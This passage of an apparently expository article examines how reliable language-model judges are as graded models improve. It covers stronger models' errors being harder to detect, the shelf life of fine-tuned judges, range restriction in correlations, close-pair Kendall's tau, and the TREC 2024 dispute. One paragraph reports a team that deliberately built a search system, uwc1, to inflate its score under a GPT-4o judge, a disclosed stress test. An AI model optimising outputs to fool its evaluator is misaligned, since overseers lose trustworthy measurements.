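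A judge that uses its own answer as a reference is close to the judge in Proposition 1. This works well as long as the judge is more accurate than the models it grades, and Lin and colleagues deliberately chose relatively weak models to grade. With stronger models, the judge may start rejecting correct answers because they differ from its own. A prompt that improved a judge's accuracy on one generation of models could therefore reduce it on a later one.

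### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

A judge that does try to check the work faces another problem. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, all with known answers. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 without seeing the right answer. They measured how often judges rejected wrong solutions, using only problems that every model had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts to keep the comparison fair.

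Wrong solutions from stronger models were much harder to detect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same company, which may have contributed to the gap, but the researchers found the same pattern in all three subject areas and for nearly all judges. It also held when they tested reasoning models and the much larger Qwen3-235B.

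Their explanation is that weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other visible slips. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so its wrong solution looks like a good one. They checked this by having a separate model look for surface-level errors, which became rarer as the solving models got stronger.

The judges did better with correct solutions, accepting more than 70% of them in most pairings and close to 100% when they came from the strongest models. So as the graded models improve, the true positive rate rises a little and the true negative rate falls a lot.

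In the previous section, a judge with fixed error rates underrated the newer model. When the error rates change, the effect on scores can be the opposite. One example uses the two true negative rates for Qwen2.5-72B and assumes, for illustration, that the true positive rate rises from 0.90 to 0.98 and the share of outputs that experts would pass rises from 50% to 80%.

| | Older model | Newer model |
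|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| True negative rate | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Pass rate according to the judge | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Judge bias | +0.11 | +0.15 |
| Percent agreement | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The judge now overrates the newer model by 15 points and misses five in six of its bad outputs. Percent agreement still goes up, as it did in the earlier example.

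Zhou and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were also better judges overall, and that this relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 even as judges became more capable. They also compared how well GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B filtered out wrong solutions. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the models producing the solutions got stronger, because both judges missed more of the errors.

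The judges' written reasoning also showed a pattern similar to Proposition 1. Judges often worked out their own solution and compared it with the one they were grading. On hard problems, in 39% of the cases where a judge rejected a correct solution, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

GPT-4o was the only proprietary model in the study, and today's judges are far more capable. But the graded models have improved too, and the finding concerns the gap between judges and the models they grade. It also depends on problems with a single right answer, so it doesn't show whether the flaws in a strong model's legal essay are as hard to spot as those in its algebra.

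### The shelf-life experiment

The studies discussed so far used general-purpose models as judges. Some developers instead train a smaller model specifically for judging, whose training data may go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by training judges on older models' responses and then having them grade newer models' responses.

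The study used two datasets with checkable answers: DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. Nine models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, the four weaker and mostly older models were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the five stronger ones 42% to 50%. On MMLU-Pro, the same two groups were right 34% to 43% and 56% to 69% of the time.

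The judges saw pairs of responses, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. Both responses came from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising a better model's style. A judge scored a point only if it chose correctly when the pair was shown in both orders, so random guessing would get 25%. The test questions were the same for the weak and strong groups and did not appear in training.

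Singh and colleagues trained judges from three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate correct verdicts, here written by GPT-4o with explanations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones. The third method combines the two. For each model and method, they trained one judge, J_weak, on weak models' responses and another, J_strong, on strong models' responses. They defined four measures using Acc_weak and Acc_strong, a judge's accuracy on weak and strong models' responses respectively. The ranges below, in percentage points, come from the judges' accuracies on unseen questions, and those for MMLU-Pro cover only the two Mistral-family judges.

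| Measure | Definition | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak) | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| CompatibilityShift | Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong) | −3.4 to +1.9 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

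FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it grades new responses instead of old ones. It was negative in all 15 cases, though often only slightly, especially on MMLU-Pro. The largest drop was for Mistral-24B with the combined recipe, which fell from 71.4% to 65.2% on DeepScaleR.

RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained on new responses by replacing the old judge with one trained on such responses. It was always positive. On DeepScaleR, the gain was at most 2 points with SFT alone and between 4.0 and 7.6 points with the recipes that included DPO. The paper's text attributes the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B, but its accuracy table shows that gain for Ministral-8B, which rose from 53.3% to 60.9% with the combined recipe. The paper also suggests that larger judges benefit more from retraining, but the table gives this little support, since the largest gain with DPO alone also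 went to an 8B model, Llama-3.1-8B, at 7.0 points.

Retrained judges lost little accuracy on the old responses. On BackCompatibility, which compares the new judge with the old one on the old models' responses, the new judge was at most 3.3 points behind and sometimes ahead. CompatibilityShift, which compares the new judge's accuracy on old responses with its accuracy on new ones, was negative in 14 of 15 cases, so the retrained judges were usually slightly better at grading the new responses, which they had trained on.

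Stale training data can't fully explain the FutureProof losses. The three models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on DeepScaleR before any judge training, about as much as the trained judges did. This fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that stronger models' errors are harder to see. But the retrained judges were mostly more accurate on strong responses than on weak ones, so a judge can learn to overcome at least some of the difficulty.

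Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, a lower-compute option in which the old judge gets a short extra round of training on new responses. They tested it only with DPO on DeepScaleR.

| Accuracy on strong models' responses | Old judge | After continual training | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
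| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The paper concludes that continual training removes most of the benefit of retraining from scratch for the two Mistral-family judges. The judges' accuracies on unseen questions don't support this, since retraining from scratch was still about 4 points better in all three cases. FutureProof is a difference between two accuracies, so it can move towards zero without the judge getting better at grading new models. It improved for every judge, but for Ministral-8B only because accuracy on the old responses fell.

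New questions lowered the judge's accuracy more than new responses did. In nearly every case, the judge was less accurate on questions it had never seen than on training questions with new responses, by up to 10 points. Evaluators often introduce harder questions when the old ones become too easy for models, so a drop in the judge's accuracy at that point may be due as much to the questions as to the models.

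The experiment is the clearest evidence that a judge can lose accuracy when the graded models change, because it kept the questions the same and varied the models that answered them. It is weaker evidence about the judges most people use, because its judges were small fine-tuned models. It also measured accuracy by whether the final answer was correct, not by an expert's opinion of quality. The strong group included larger models as well as newer ones, so the results reflect capability more than age.

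### Frontier judges in 2026

Prompted frontier models have become much better judges, at least on questions with a right answer. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, agreed with the correctness labels 67% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February 2026, reached 96%. But the two newer models' agreement with the MT-Bench expert votes was only about two points higher than GPT-4o's. Newer models are also not always better judges. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, scored only 70% on JudgeBench and had the lowest MT-Bench agreement of all 21 judges.

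Yang and colleagues found robust gains only when moving from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next smallest. That step raised accuracy on LLMBar, which tests how well judges assess whether responses follow instructions, from 46% to 62%. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points.

Both studies gave new judges a fixed set of responses. They show that someone who upgrades to a strong current judge can expect better verdicts on correctness, but not whether the improvement is enough to offset the subtler errors of newly released models.

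An older judge isn't necessarily worse. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared OpenAI judges released over a 17-month period with a current Claude judge. Agreement rose gradually with the capability of the OpenAI judge and did not jump at any training date. If that holds more widely, a capable judge could stay useful for some time after newer ones appear. However, the study compared the judges with another model rather than human experts, so they could share the same mistakes.

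The same study shows that the measured improvement between generations can depend heavily on the judge. On a measure of restraint in giving advice, the gain from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 was 1.42 points with the Claude judge, 1.00 with GPT-5.4 and 0.38 with GLM-5. All three judges scored the newer model higher, but a developer using only the Claude judge would have reported nearly four times the gain measured with GLM-5.

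A direct test would keep one frontier judge fixed and have people grade its verdicts on successive generations of models. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which studies how language models build risk-prediction tools for areas such as child welfare, includes a small version of this test. The researchers validated their judge against their own labels, then did so again after adding five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Agreement remained high on the study's main measure, so the judge appears to have stayed reliable despite a large jump in the graded models' capability.

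On another measure, the judge passed all 105 responses, and the researchers agreed with it on 102, or 97%. But the judge missed all three inaccuracies they found, so its true negative rate and kappa were both zero. Three cases are too few to conclude that it can't detect such errors, because a judge that catches them half the time would still miss three in a row one time in eight.

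## Breaking agreement down by the capability of the graded models

Most meta-evaluations report a single correlation across all the graded models, weak and strong. Suppose half the models deserve scores around 60 and the other half around 80, with a standard deviation of 3 within each half. A judge that gave every weaker model exactly 60 and every stronger model exactly 80 would have a correlation of 0.96 with the true scores, although it couldn't tell any two strong models apart. Nearly all of the correlation comes from the gap between the halves. Someone choosing between two strong models needs to know how well the judge does within the stronger half, which the overall correlation barely measures.

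### Close pairs

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) raised this problem for the automatic measures that preceded language-model judges. Researchers validated those measures on systems of very different quality, then used them to claim small improvements. On ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one, the typical claimed improvement was half a point. Kendall's tau between ROUGE and human rankings was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another over all pairs of systems, but only 0.08 and 0.00 over pairs less than half a point apart.

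Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, applied the same method to evaluations that use language-model judges:

1. Take the models that have both a score from the judge and a place in a human ranking, here the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.
2. For every pair of models, calculate the difference between the judge's two scores.
3. Keep only the pairs whose difference is below a margin. Xu and colleagues were most interested in the size of improvement that recent papers report, which is about 2 points on most of these evaluations and 0.5 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.
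4. Calculate Kendall's tau over the remaining pairs.

The margin applies to the judge's scores because a developer with a new model can see only those scores. On AlpacaEval, for example, the score is the share of 805 prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed reference model's answer. The length-controlled version corrects for judges' preference for long answers.

| Evaluation | All pairs | Under 2 points apart | Under 5 | Under 10 |
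|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.196 | 0.517 | 0.730 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.319 | 0.616 | 0.763 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.583 | −0.140 | 0.235 | 0.336 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 | 0.325 | 0.470 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.384 | 0.333 | 0.633 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.076 | 0.555 | 0.739 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.788 | 0.788 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.869 means the judge and the voters order about 93% of pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.196 means about 60%. So a two-point lead on length-controlled AlpacaEval predicts which model people would prefer only slightly better than a coin toss. MT-Bench looks like an exception only because two points is a large gap on its scale. At its typical margin of 0.5, tau is 0.349.

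Some of this would happen even with a perfect judge. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the choice of prompts alone makes the difference between two models uncertain by roughly 2 points. More prompts would reduce that part of the error. Deutsch and colleagues recommend scoring systems on the whole test set, including outputs that no human has graded. In their data, this narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlation by 51% on one dataset and 16% on the other.

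The smallest margins leave very few pairs. Xu and colleagues report a tau of −1 for pairs less than 0.3 points apart on MixEval-Hard. This means every pair was in the wrong order, but there were almost certainly only a handful of them. For WildBench, another evaluation that compares models with references, they report a tau of 0.900 over all pairs and 0.455 for pairs under 2 points apart. The paper lists the scores of all 21 models, and only 11 pairs are that close. WildBench orders eight of them as the voters do and three the other way, so one more error would have lowered tau to 0.27.

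The human ranking also has limits. Expert graders might order close models differently from Arena's voters, and the main comparisons use the leaderboard of May 2024. The pairs are also mostly models from different developers, whereas developers often compare versions of a single model. In machine translation, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigating the Metrics Maze* that a two-point gain on BLEU, an older measure of word overlap, matched human judgment about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. Newer measures based on trained models were much less sensitive to whether the systems were related, so it's hard to say whether the AlpacaEval figures are too pessimistic for a developer comparing two versions of its own model.

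### Capability tiers

Restricting tau to close pairs shows how a judge handles small differences, but it mixes close pairs of weak models with close pairs of strong ones. Xu and colleagues therefore also sorted the models by human score into four tiers of roughly equal size, ranked the models within each tier by the judge's scores and by the human scores, and averaged the absolute difference between the two ranks. If the voters rank three models 1, 2, 3 and the judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, the average rank error is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67. Rank errors grow with the size of the tier, so they are only comparable between tiers of similar size. Random ordering would give an average error of 1.6 places among five models and about 4 among twelve.

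They used this method to study the choice of reference model. If a reference is so strong that it beats two weak models on every prompt, both have a win rate of zero and the evaluation can't separate them. To see how much this matters without any judge error, they took 55,000 human votes on 64 models and re-ranked the models using only the votes that involved a single reference. With GPT-4 Preview, AlpacaEval's usual reference, tau with the official ranking was 0.40. With Claude Instant, it was 0.58. GPT-4 Preview ranked the top quarter of models better than any other reference did, but it was poor for the other tiers. The best reference for the bottom quarter came from the quarter just above it. (Each reference had only about 80 votes per opponent on average, so chance also lowers these figures.)

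The pattern was less clear with a language model as judge. Xu and colleagues reran AlpacaEval on 46 models with 20 different references. References from the weakest tier gave the smallest rank errors within tiers but the lowest overall tau, 0.705 against 0.742 to 0.752 for the other tiers. Both results can hold because the rank error ignores mistakes between tiers. For models under 2 points apart, no tier of references reached a tau above 0.14. They found no clear rule for choosing a reference and recommend reconsidering the choice as better models appear. Changing the reference can change the measured agreement even if the judge and the graded models stay the same.

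Using several references might help. WildBench averages the results from three references, and on close pairs the average had a tau of 0.455, although none of the three exceeded zero alone. But this result comes from very few pairs, and using three references takes three times as many judgments as using one. When Xu and colleagues spread AlpacaEval's usual number of judgments over references from several tiers, they found no consistent improvement.

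They didn't calculate rank errors by tier for WildBench because it had too few models, but their list of scores allows a rough check. WildBench ranks the six top-tier models in the same order as the voters. It makes five errors within tiers, three in the second tier and two in the third. The models in those two tiers are also the closest together, spanning 49 and 53 points on the Arena scale, compared with 76 in the top tier and 94 in the bottom one. In this small sample, the errors seem to come more from models being close in score than from models being strong.

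### A worse judge or a narrower field

A low correlation among strong models can mean that the judge makes larger errors on them, or only that the models are closer together. Suppose each judge score is the true quality plus an error unrelated to it. Write σ_Q for the standard deviation, or spread, of quality and σ_E for the spread of the errors. The covariance between judge score and quality is then σ_Q², and the variance of the judge's scores is σ_Q² + σ_E². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

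correlation = σ_Q² / (σ_Q × √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)) = σ_Q / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

The table applies this to three cases. The values of tau assume that quality and errors follow normal distributions.

| | Quality spread | Error spread | Correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide field, original judge | 10 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Narrow field, same judge | 3 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Wide field, worse judge | 10 | 16.7 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

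The correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.51 when the graded models are closer in capability, even though the judge is as accurate as before. It falls just as far if the models still differ widely but the judge's errors more than triple. Either way, the judge is less useful for ranking. When the models are close in capability, grading them on more prompts will help to the extent that the judge's errors are random. If instead the judge has become worse at grading the new outputs, it may need a new judging prompt or replacement.

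Correlation tends to fall when the things being measured span a narrower range. Statisticians call this range restriction, and medical researchers have dealt with it for decades. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) compared two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94 over all 17 people, but 0.88 among those with readings below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 among those above. They point out that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well in both halves than overall, and they recommend looking at the spread of the differences between the two methods.

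Translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician, show range restriction in recent model outputs. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translate ten passages from each of two works. *On Mixtures* is an expository treatise with published English translations, while *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a collection of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. At least two specialists marked the errors in each of the 60 translations without knowing which model had produced it, then settled their differences. Scores started at 100 and lost 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 25 for each critical one, with the deductions adjusted for length.

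The treatise translations were mostly good, with a mean of 95.2 and a spread of 4.8. The recipe translations averaged 79.9 with a spread of 26.2, mainly because two passages full of rare drug names were translated badly. Zainaldin and colleagues compared these scores with seven automatic measures, which raise the same problem as language-model judges although they are not judges of that kind. The best measure, BERTScore, compares the meaning of words in a translation with those in a reference. Its correlation with the experts' scores was 0.75 over all 60 translations, 0.85 on the recipes and −0.10 on the treatise. Zainaldin and colleagues conclude that such measures can't distinguish among good translations.

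That is true in practice, but BERTScore was no more erratic on the good translations than on the others. The scatter around a fitted straight line is the spread of the scores times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. BERTScore's spread was 1.0 on the treatise and 1.7 on the recipes, so its scatter was about 1.0 on the treatise and 0.9 on the recipes. For COMET, a measure trained on human ratings, the scatter was 1.9 and 2.4. If BERTScore had tracked quality on the treatise as it did on the recipes, the narrow range would still have cut its correlation to between 0.25 and 0.3. The observed correlation of −0.10 is lower, but with 30 translations the gap is only slightly larger than chance would readily produce. Most of the fall therefore comes from the narrow range, and it is unclear from these data whether BERTScore also became less accurate.

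### How to tell them apart

For numerical scores, the most direct test is to subtract the expert grade from the judge's score for every output and compare the spread of these differences between tiers. In the example above, the spread would be 5 in both the wide and narrow fields, but 16.7 for the worse judge.

Expert grades contain errors too. If the experts' errors have a spread of 4 and the judge's have a spread of 5, the differences between judge and expert have a spread of √(25 + 16), or 6.4, in both the wide and the narrow field. The comparison still works as long as the experts are equally consistent in both tiers. Two experts can check this by grading the same outputs separately. The spread of the differences between their grades, divided by √2, estimates the error of one expert, here 4. Subtracting the square of that estimate from the square of the judge–expert spread gives the judge's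 error variance.

The spread of the differences can mislead by itself. In the narrow field, a judge that gave every output the same score would have an error spread of only 3, which is better than the working judge's 5. A fitted line reveals the problem because the useless judge's line is flat. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, note that restricting the range of one variable lowers the correlation but doesn't change the line for predicting the other, apart from random variation. A line predicting judge scores from expert grades should therefore have a similar slope in each tier. Noise in the expert grades flattens the line, especially in a narrow tier, so it's best to average several experts' grades there.

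For pass-or-fail grades, the true positive and true negative rates serve the same purpose. They show that Zhou and colleagues' judges really were less accurate when grading strong models' wrong solutions.

For rankings, the equivalent check compares pairs of models that have the same gap in expert scores but different levels of capability. If the judge correctly orders 80% of pairs of weak models that experts score 3 points apart, it should do about as well on pairs of strong models 3 points apart. Kocmi and colleagues raised this question for translation measures but lacked the data to answer it, even with human grades for 6,530 pairs of systems. Few groups testing language-model judges have nearly that many pairs, so comparing error rates or the spread of errors on individual outputs will usually be more practical.

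### Choosing tiers, sample sizes and what to report

Two to four tiers are usually enough, and the evaluator should define them before calculating any agreement. The tiers should be based on information other than the grades being compared, such as release dates or results on a separate benchmark. Sorting by the same expert grades can make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose output quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and expert error has a standard deviation of 5. Outputs that the experts place 15 points above average are really only about 12 points above it on average, because some were graded too generously. An unbiased judge would then appear to underrate the top tier by about 3 points. Sorting by the judge's scores has the opposite effect, making the judge appear to overrate the top tier.

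If there is no outside information for defining the tiers, some of the experts can define them and the others can provide the grades, as He and colleagues did when they sorted commit messages by how much people disagreed about them. On the most disputed messages, GPT-4 appeared to beat the human raters by 0.24 at assessing explanations of a change. The lead shrank to 0.06 with a fairer human baseline, and to 0.03 when some raters chose the disputed messages and others graded them.

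Models in every tier should answer the same prompts, since harder prompts alone can lower agreement. The graded outputs should be a random sample within each tier. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) instead collected human ratings for 300 responses spread evenly over low, middle and high judge scores, and it cautions that the wider range inflates the agreement figures. Evaluators who deliberately over-sample rare kinds of output should reweight the results to match the natural proportions of those outputs.

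The sample size depends on which measure the evaluator wants to compare. These are rough minimums that assume independent outputs:

- For an error spread, 100 graded outputs per tier. Two tiers' spreads then have to differ by about 20% before the difference stands out from sampling noise.
- For a true negative rate near 80%, about 60 outputs that the experts failed, which gives a margin of ten points either way. If the experts fail only 10% of a strong tier's outputs, finding 60 takes about 600 grades.
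- For rankings, at least 15 pairs of models, the point below which Xu and colleagues left out most of their WildBench results. Even that is very few. If the judge orders 80% of 15 pairs correctly, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, or 0.4 on Kendall's tau. Kocmi and colleagues used groups of 300 pairs.

The experts won't be able to separate some close pairs either. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) calculates accuracy twice, once over all pairs and once over only those whose human grades differ significantly. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) proposes a softer version that gives partial credit. For each pair, it compares the statistical confidence that one system is better based on the human grades with the same confidence based on the automatic scores. A measure therefore loses credit when its scores show a clear winner but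 the human grades show a tie.

It also helps to report the smallest gap between models at which the judge can be trusted. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) finds the smallest difference between models at which a shortened benchmark agrees with the full one on a chosen share of model pairs, such as 80%. An evaluator could do the same for a judge and its experts, separately for each tier if there are enough pairs.

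For each tier, a report should then give:

- the number of models, outputs and expert-failed outputs, and how the evaluator chose the tiers
- the mean and spread of the expert grades
- the judge bias, and either the error spread and slope or the true positive and true negative rates
- the human baseline on the same outputs
- the correlation or Kendall's tau, if wanted, for all pairs and for close ones
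- a confidence interval for each figure, with a correction if there are many comparisons between tiers.

Reports of agreement can easily leave out the spread of the grades. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which studies how models use analogies, reports that a judge's correlation with human raters was 0.81 on outputs from Qwen-2.5-14B but 0.50 on those from Llama-3.1-8B. It attributes the lower figure to smaller differences among the Llama outputs. That is plausible, but readers would need the spread of the human ratings for each model to check it. Some of the gap may also be chance, since there were 30 items per model.

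*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of obscure knowledge, comes closer. It reports results separately for four frontier models graded by GPT-5.6-Sol and by three graduate annotators. Agreement ranged from 90% to 93% and kappa from 0.82 to 0.88. The study gives both sets of scores, which show that the judge scored all four models too high, by 0.9 to 2.0 points, with the largest error on its own answers. The judge still ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did, although the two lowest-scoring models were only 1.5 points apart.

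## Disagreement about the highest-ranked systems

People mostly use a ranking to find the best system, or to show that a new system beats it, so a judge's mistakes do the most harm near the top. Mistakes are also more likely there, because a system can score high by being good or by being overrated, and the highest scorers are usually both. This happens even when the judge is not biased toward any system and is as accurate on strong systems as on weak ones.

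### Selection on judge error

Suppose each system's judge score is its true quality plus an unrelated error that averages zero, and that both follow normal distributions. With σ_Q for the spread of quality and σ_E for the spread of the errors,

expected error = (score − average score) × σ_E² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

The expected fraction of a system's lead over the average that comes from error is error's share of the total variance in scores. For example, if error has a standard deviation of 5 and quality has a standard deviation of 10, the fraction is 25/125, so error accounts for 1.2 points of a 6-point lead. If the systems are closer in quality, with a standard deviation of 3, the fraction rises to 25/34, and error accounts for 4.4 of the 6 points.

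The top-ranked system benefits most from error because its score is furthest above average. With 20 systems and a quality spread of 3, the top score is typically about 10.9 points above average, and 8.0 of those points are error. That system's true quality is 2.9 points above average, while the system with the highest true quality is typically 5.6 points above.

Retesting the winner on new prompts removes the error caused by the original prompts. It doesn't remove a lasting bias in the judge, such as a bias toward the winner's long answers, which only human grades can expose. Developers increase the error in the winner's score when they try many versions of a system and release the one the judge scores highest. Human graders may then disagree with the judge, as they did with the automatic scores that ranked one system first at WMT25, a machine translation competition.

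Someone who studies only the systems the judge ranks highest will mostly find ones it overrates. Selecting by expert grades has the opposite effect, as it does with capability tiers, and mostly turns up systems the judge underrates.

### The TREC 2024 dispute

The most detailed argument about judges and top systems concerns search engines. In a 2024 task at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation campaign hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, each system received 301 queries and returned a ranked list of 100 passages for each. Human assessors or a judge grade the passages for relevance, and a formula called nDCG turns the grades into a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when the most relevant passages come first. The judge, UMBRELA, prompts GPT-4o. It graded passages the systems had found, not text they had written, so the results apply to other judges only by analogy.

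Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared four ways of grading the passages: the judge (UMBRELA) alone, NIST's assessors alone, and two procedures that combined them. Kendall's tau between the judge's and the assessors' rankings of the systems was 0.89. They concluded that UMBRELA can replace manual grading for measuring how well whole systems perform. The combined procedures didn't match the assessors' ranking any better than UMBRELA alone did, so the researchers saw no obvious benefit in having people help the judge.

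Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that the tau of 0.89 came partly from weak systems that any method could tell apart. When the 75 systems were ranked by the human grades, tau was still about 0.84 among the top 60. It was 0.51 among the top 20, where the judge and the assessors ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs differently, and 0.56 among the top 15. The assessors ranked the judge's first choice fifth, and the judge ranked the assessors' first choice sixth.

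As a deliberate test, the WaterlooClarke team built one of the entries, uwc1, to score well with a language-model judge. They pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a language model compare the best ones in pairs. The system ranked 5th on UMBRELA's grades and 28th on the human assessors' grades.

The same team's other entry, uwc2, re-sorted the organisers' baseline results using relevance grades from a language model. This moved the baseline from 7th to 3rd in the judge's ranking and from 9th to 4th in the assessors' ranking. Building a judge into a system can therefore improve it, and the judge's score alone can't distinguish a real improvement like uwc2 from an inflated one like uwc1.

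Clarke and Dietz also simulated every team re-sorting its results by UMBRELA's labels, as described earlier. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems, 0.38 among the top 10 and −0.40 among the top 5.

The last figure looks worse than it is because it covers only five systems. A tau of −0.40 means that seven of their ten pairs were in the wrong order, and a random ordering would do at least that badly about a quarter of the time. Among the top 20, tau fell only from 0.51 to 0.44, so most of the disagreement at the top was there before the re-sorting.

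### How much of it is noise

Clarke and Dietz concede that chance may explain some of the differences, since assessors graded only 27 of the queries and the comparison has no error bars. With so few queries, the judge's mistakes on individual queries have little opportunity to cancel out, so more queries would probably raise the top-20 figure. But the small sample also weakens the case for replacing the assessors, because it makes it equally hard to show that the judge ranks the top systems correctly.

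Range restriction must also account for part of the fall. By a rough calculation, if quality and judge error are both normally distributed, a judge that is equally accurate on all 75 systems and has a tau of 0.89 across them should have a tau of about 0.75 among the top 20. The observed 0.51 is clearly lower. Either UMBRELA was less accurate on the best systems, or those systems were closer in quality than a normal distribution would predict, or the difference was due to chance.

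The 23-place difference for uwc1 is harder to put down to chance, because the system's builders set out to produce such a difference. Without that intent, one difference of this size somewhere among 75 systems might not mean much.

The 2025 round is a partial replication. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 46 search systems on 22 longer queries, graded by NIST's assessors and by an ensemble that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and open-weight models. The paper describes the ensemble as a reliable substitute for manual grading of whole systems. It gives no separate figures for the highest-ranked ones, but these can be calculated from the published scores.

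| Systems compared, by human grades | 2024 | 2024, all re-sorted by the judge | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | – | 0.92 |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 | – |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 | 0.60 |

Agreement again falls towards the top, but from a higher level. For the top 20, the same rough calculation predicts a tau of 0.84, close to the observed 0.81, so the narrower range explains nearly all of that fall. In the top 10, the judge and the assessors order 11 pairs differently. Ten of those pairs involve only the systems that the assessors placed fourth to ninth, whose scores all lie within 0.013 of each other. If the difference between two systems has a standard deviation of 0.1 across queries, a modest assumption, its average over 22 queries has a standard error of about 0.02. The assessors' order for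 those six systems is therefore close to arbitrary. The judge and the assessors agreed on first and second place.

The 2025 results don't show the judge failing on the highest-ranked systems, though they can't rule out small failures. It isn't clear why the results are better than in 2024, because the judge was stronger and the queries and entries were also different.

The results were less clear for answers written by language models in the same track. Assessors checked how many essential facts each answer covered, and a fully automatic pipeline did the same using facts that language models had extracted. Of the 20 systems that the assessors graded in full, the one they ranked third came seventh in the automatic ranking.

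Neither year's comparison shows how far a second team of human assessors would have reordered the top systems. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese test collection, gives some idea by ranking fifteen search systems by reference grades and again by the grades of each of four human annotators. With one annotator's grades, the third-place system dropped to ninth. This is probably an extreme case, because the systems were ranked by the share of relevant passages among the first ten, which a single changed grade can move by ten points. Still, a language-model judge that moves a top system by a few places may be doing no worse than a person would.

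Many newer validation studies still report only a correlation for the whole ranking. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), for example, reports tau values of 0.90 to 0.93 over sixteen systems. These values are as high as the ones that started the dispute, and they also don't show whether the judge and human experts agree about the highest-ranked systems.

### Measures that give more weight to the top

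Cutting a ranking off at 20 or 15 systems is arbitrary, and the result can fluctuate, as it does in the 2024 figures. A top-weighted correlation uses the whole ranking but penalises mistakes near the top more heavily. The most common one, τ_AP, takes each system in the judge's ranking from second place to last and calculates the share of the systems above it that experts also rank above it. It then averages these shares and rescales the average to run from −1 to 1.

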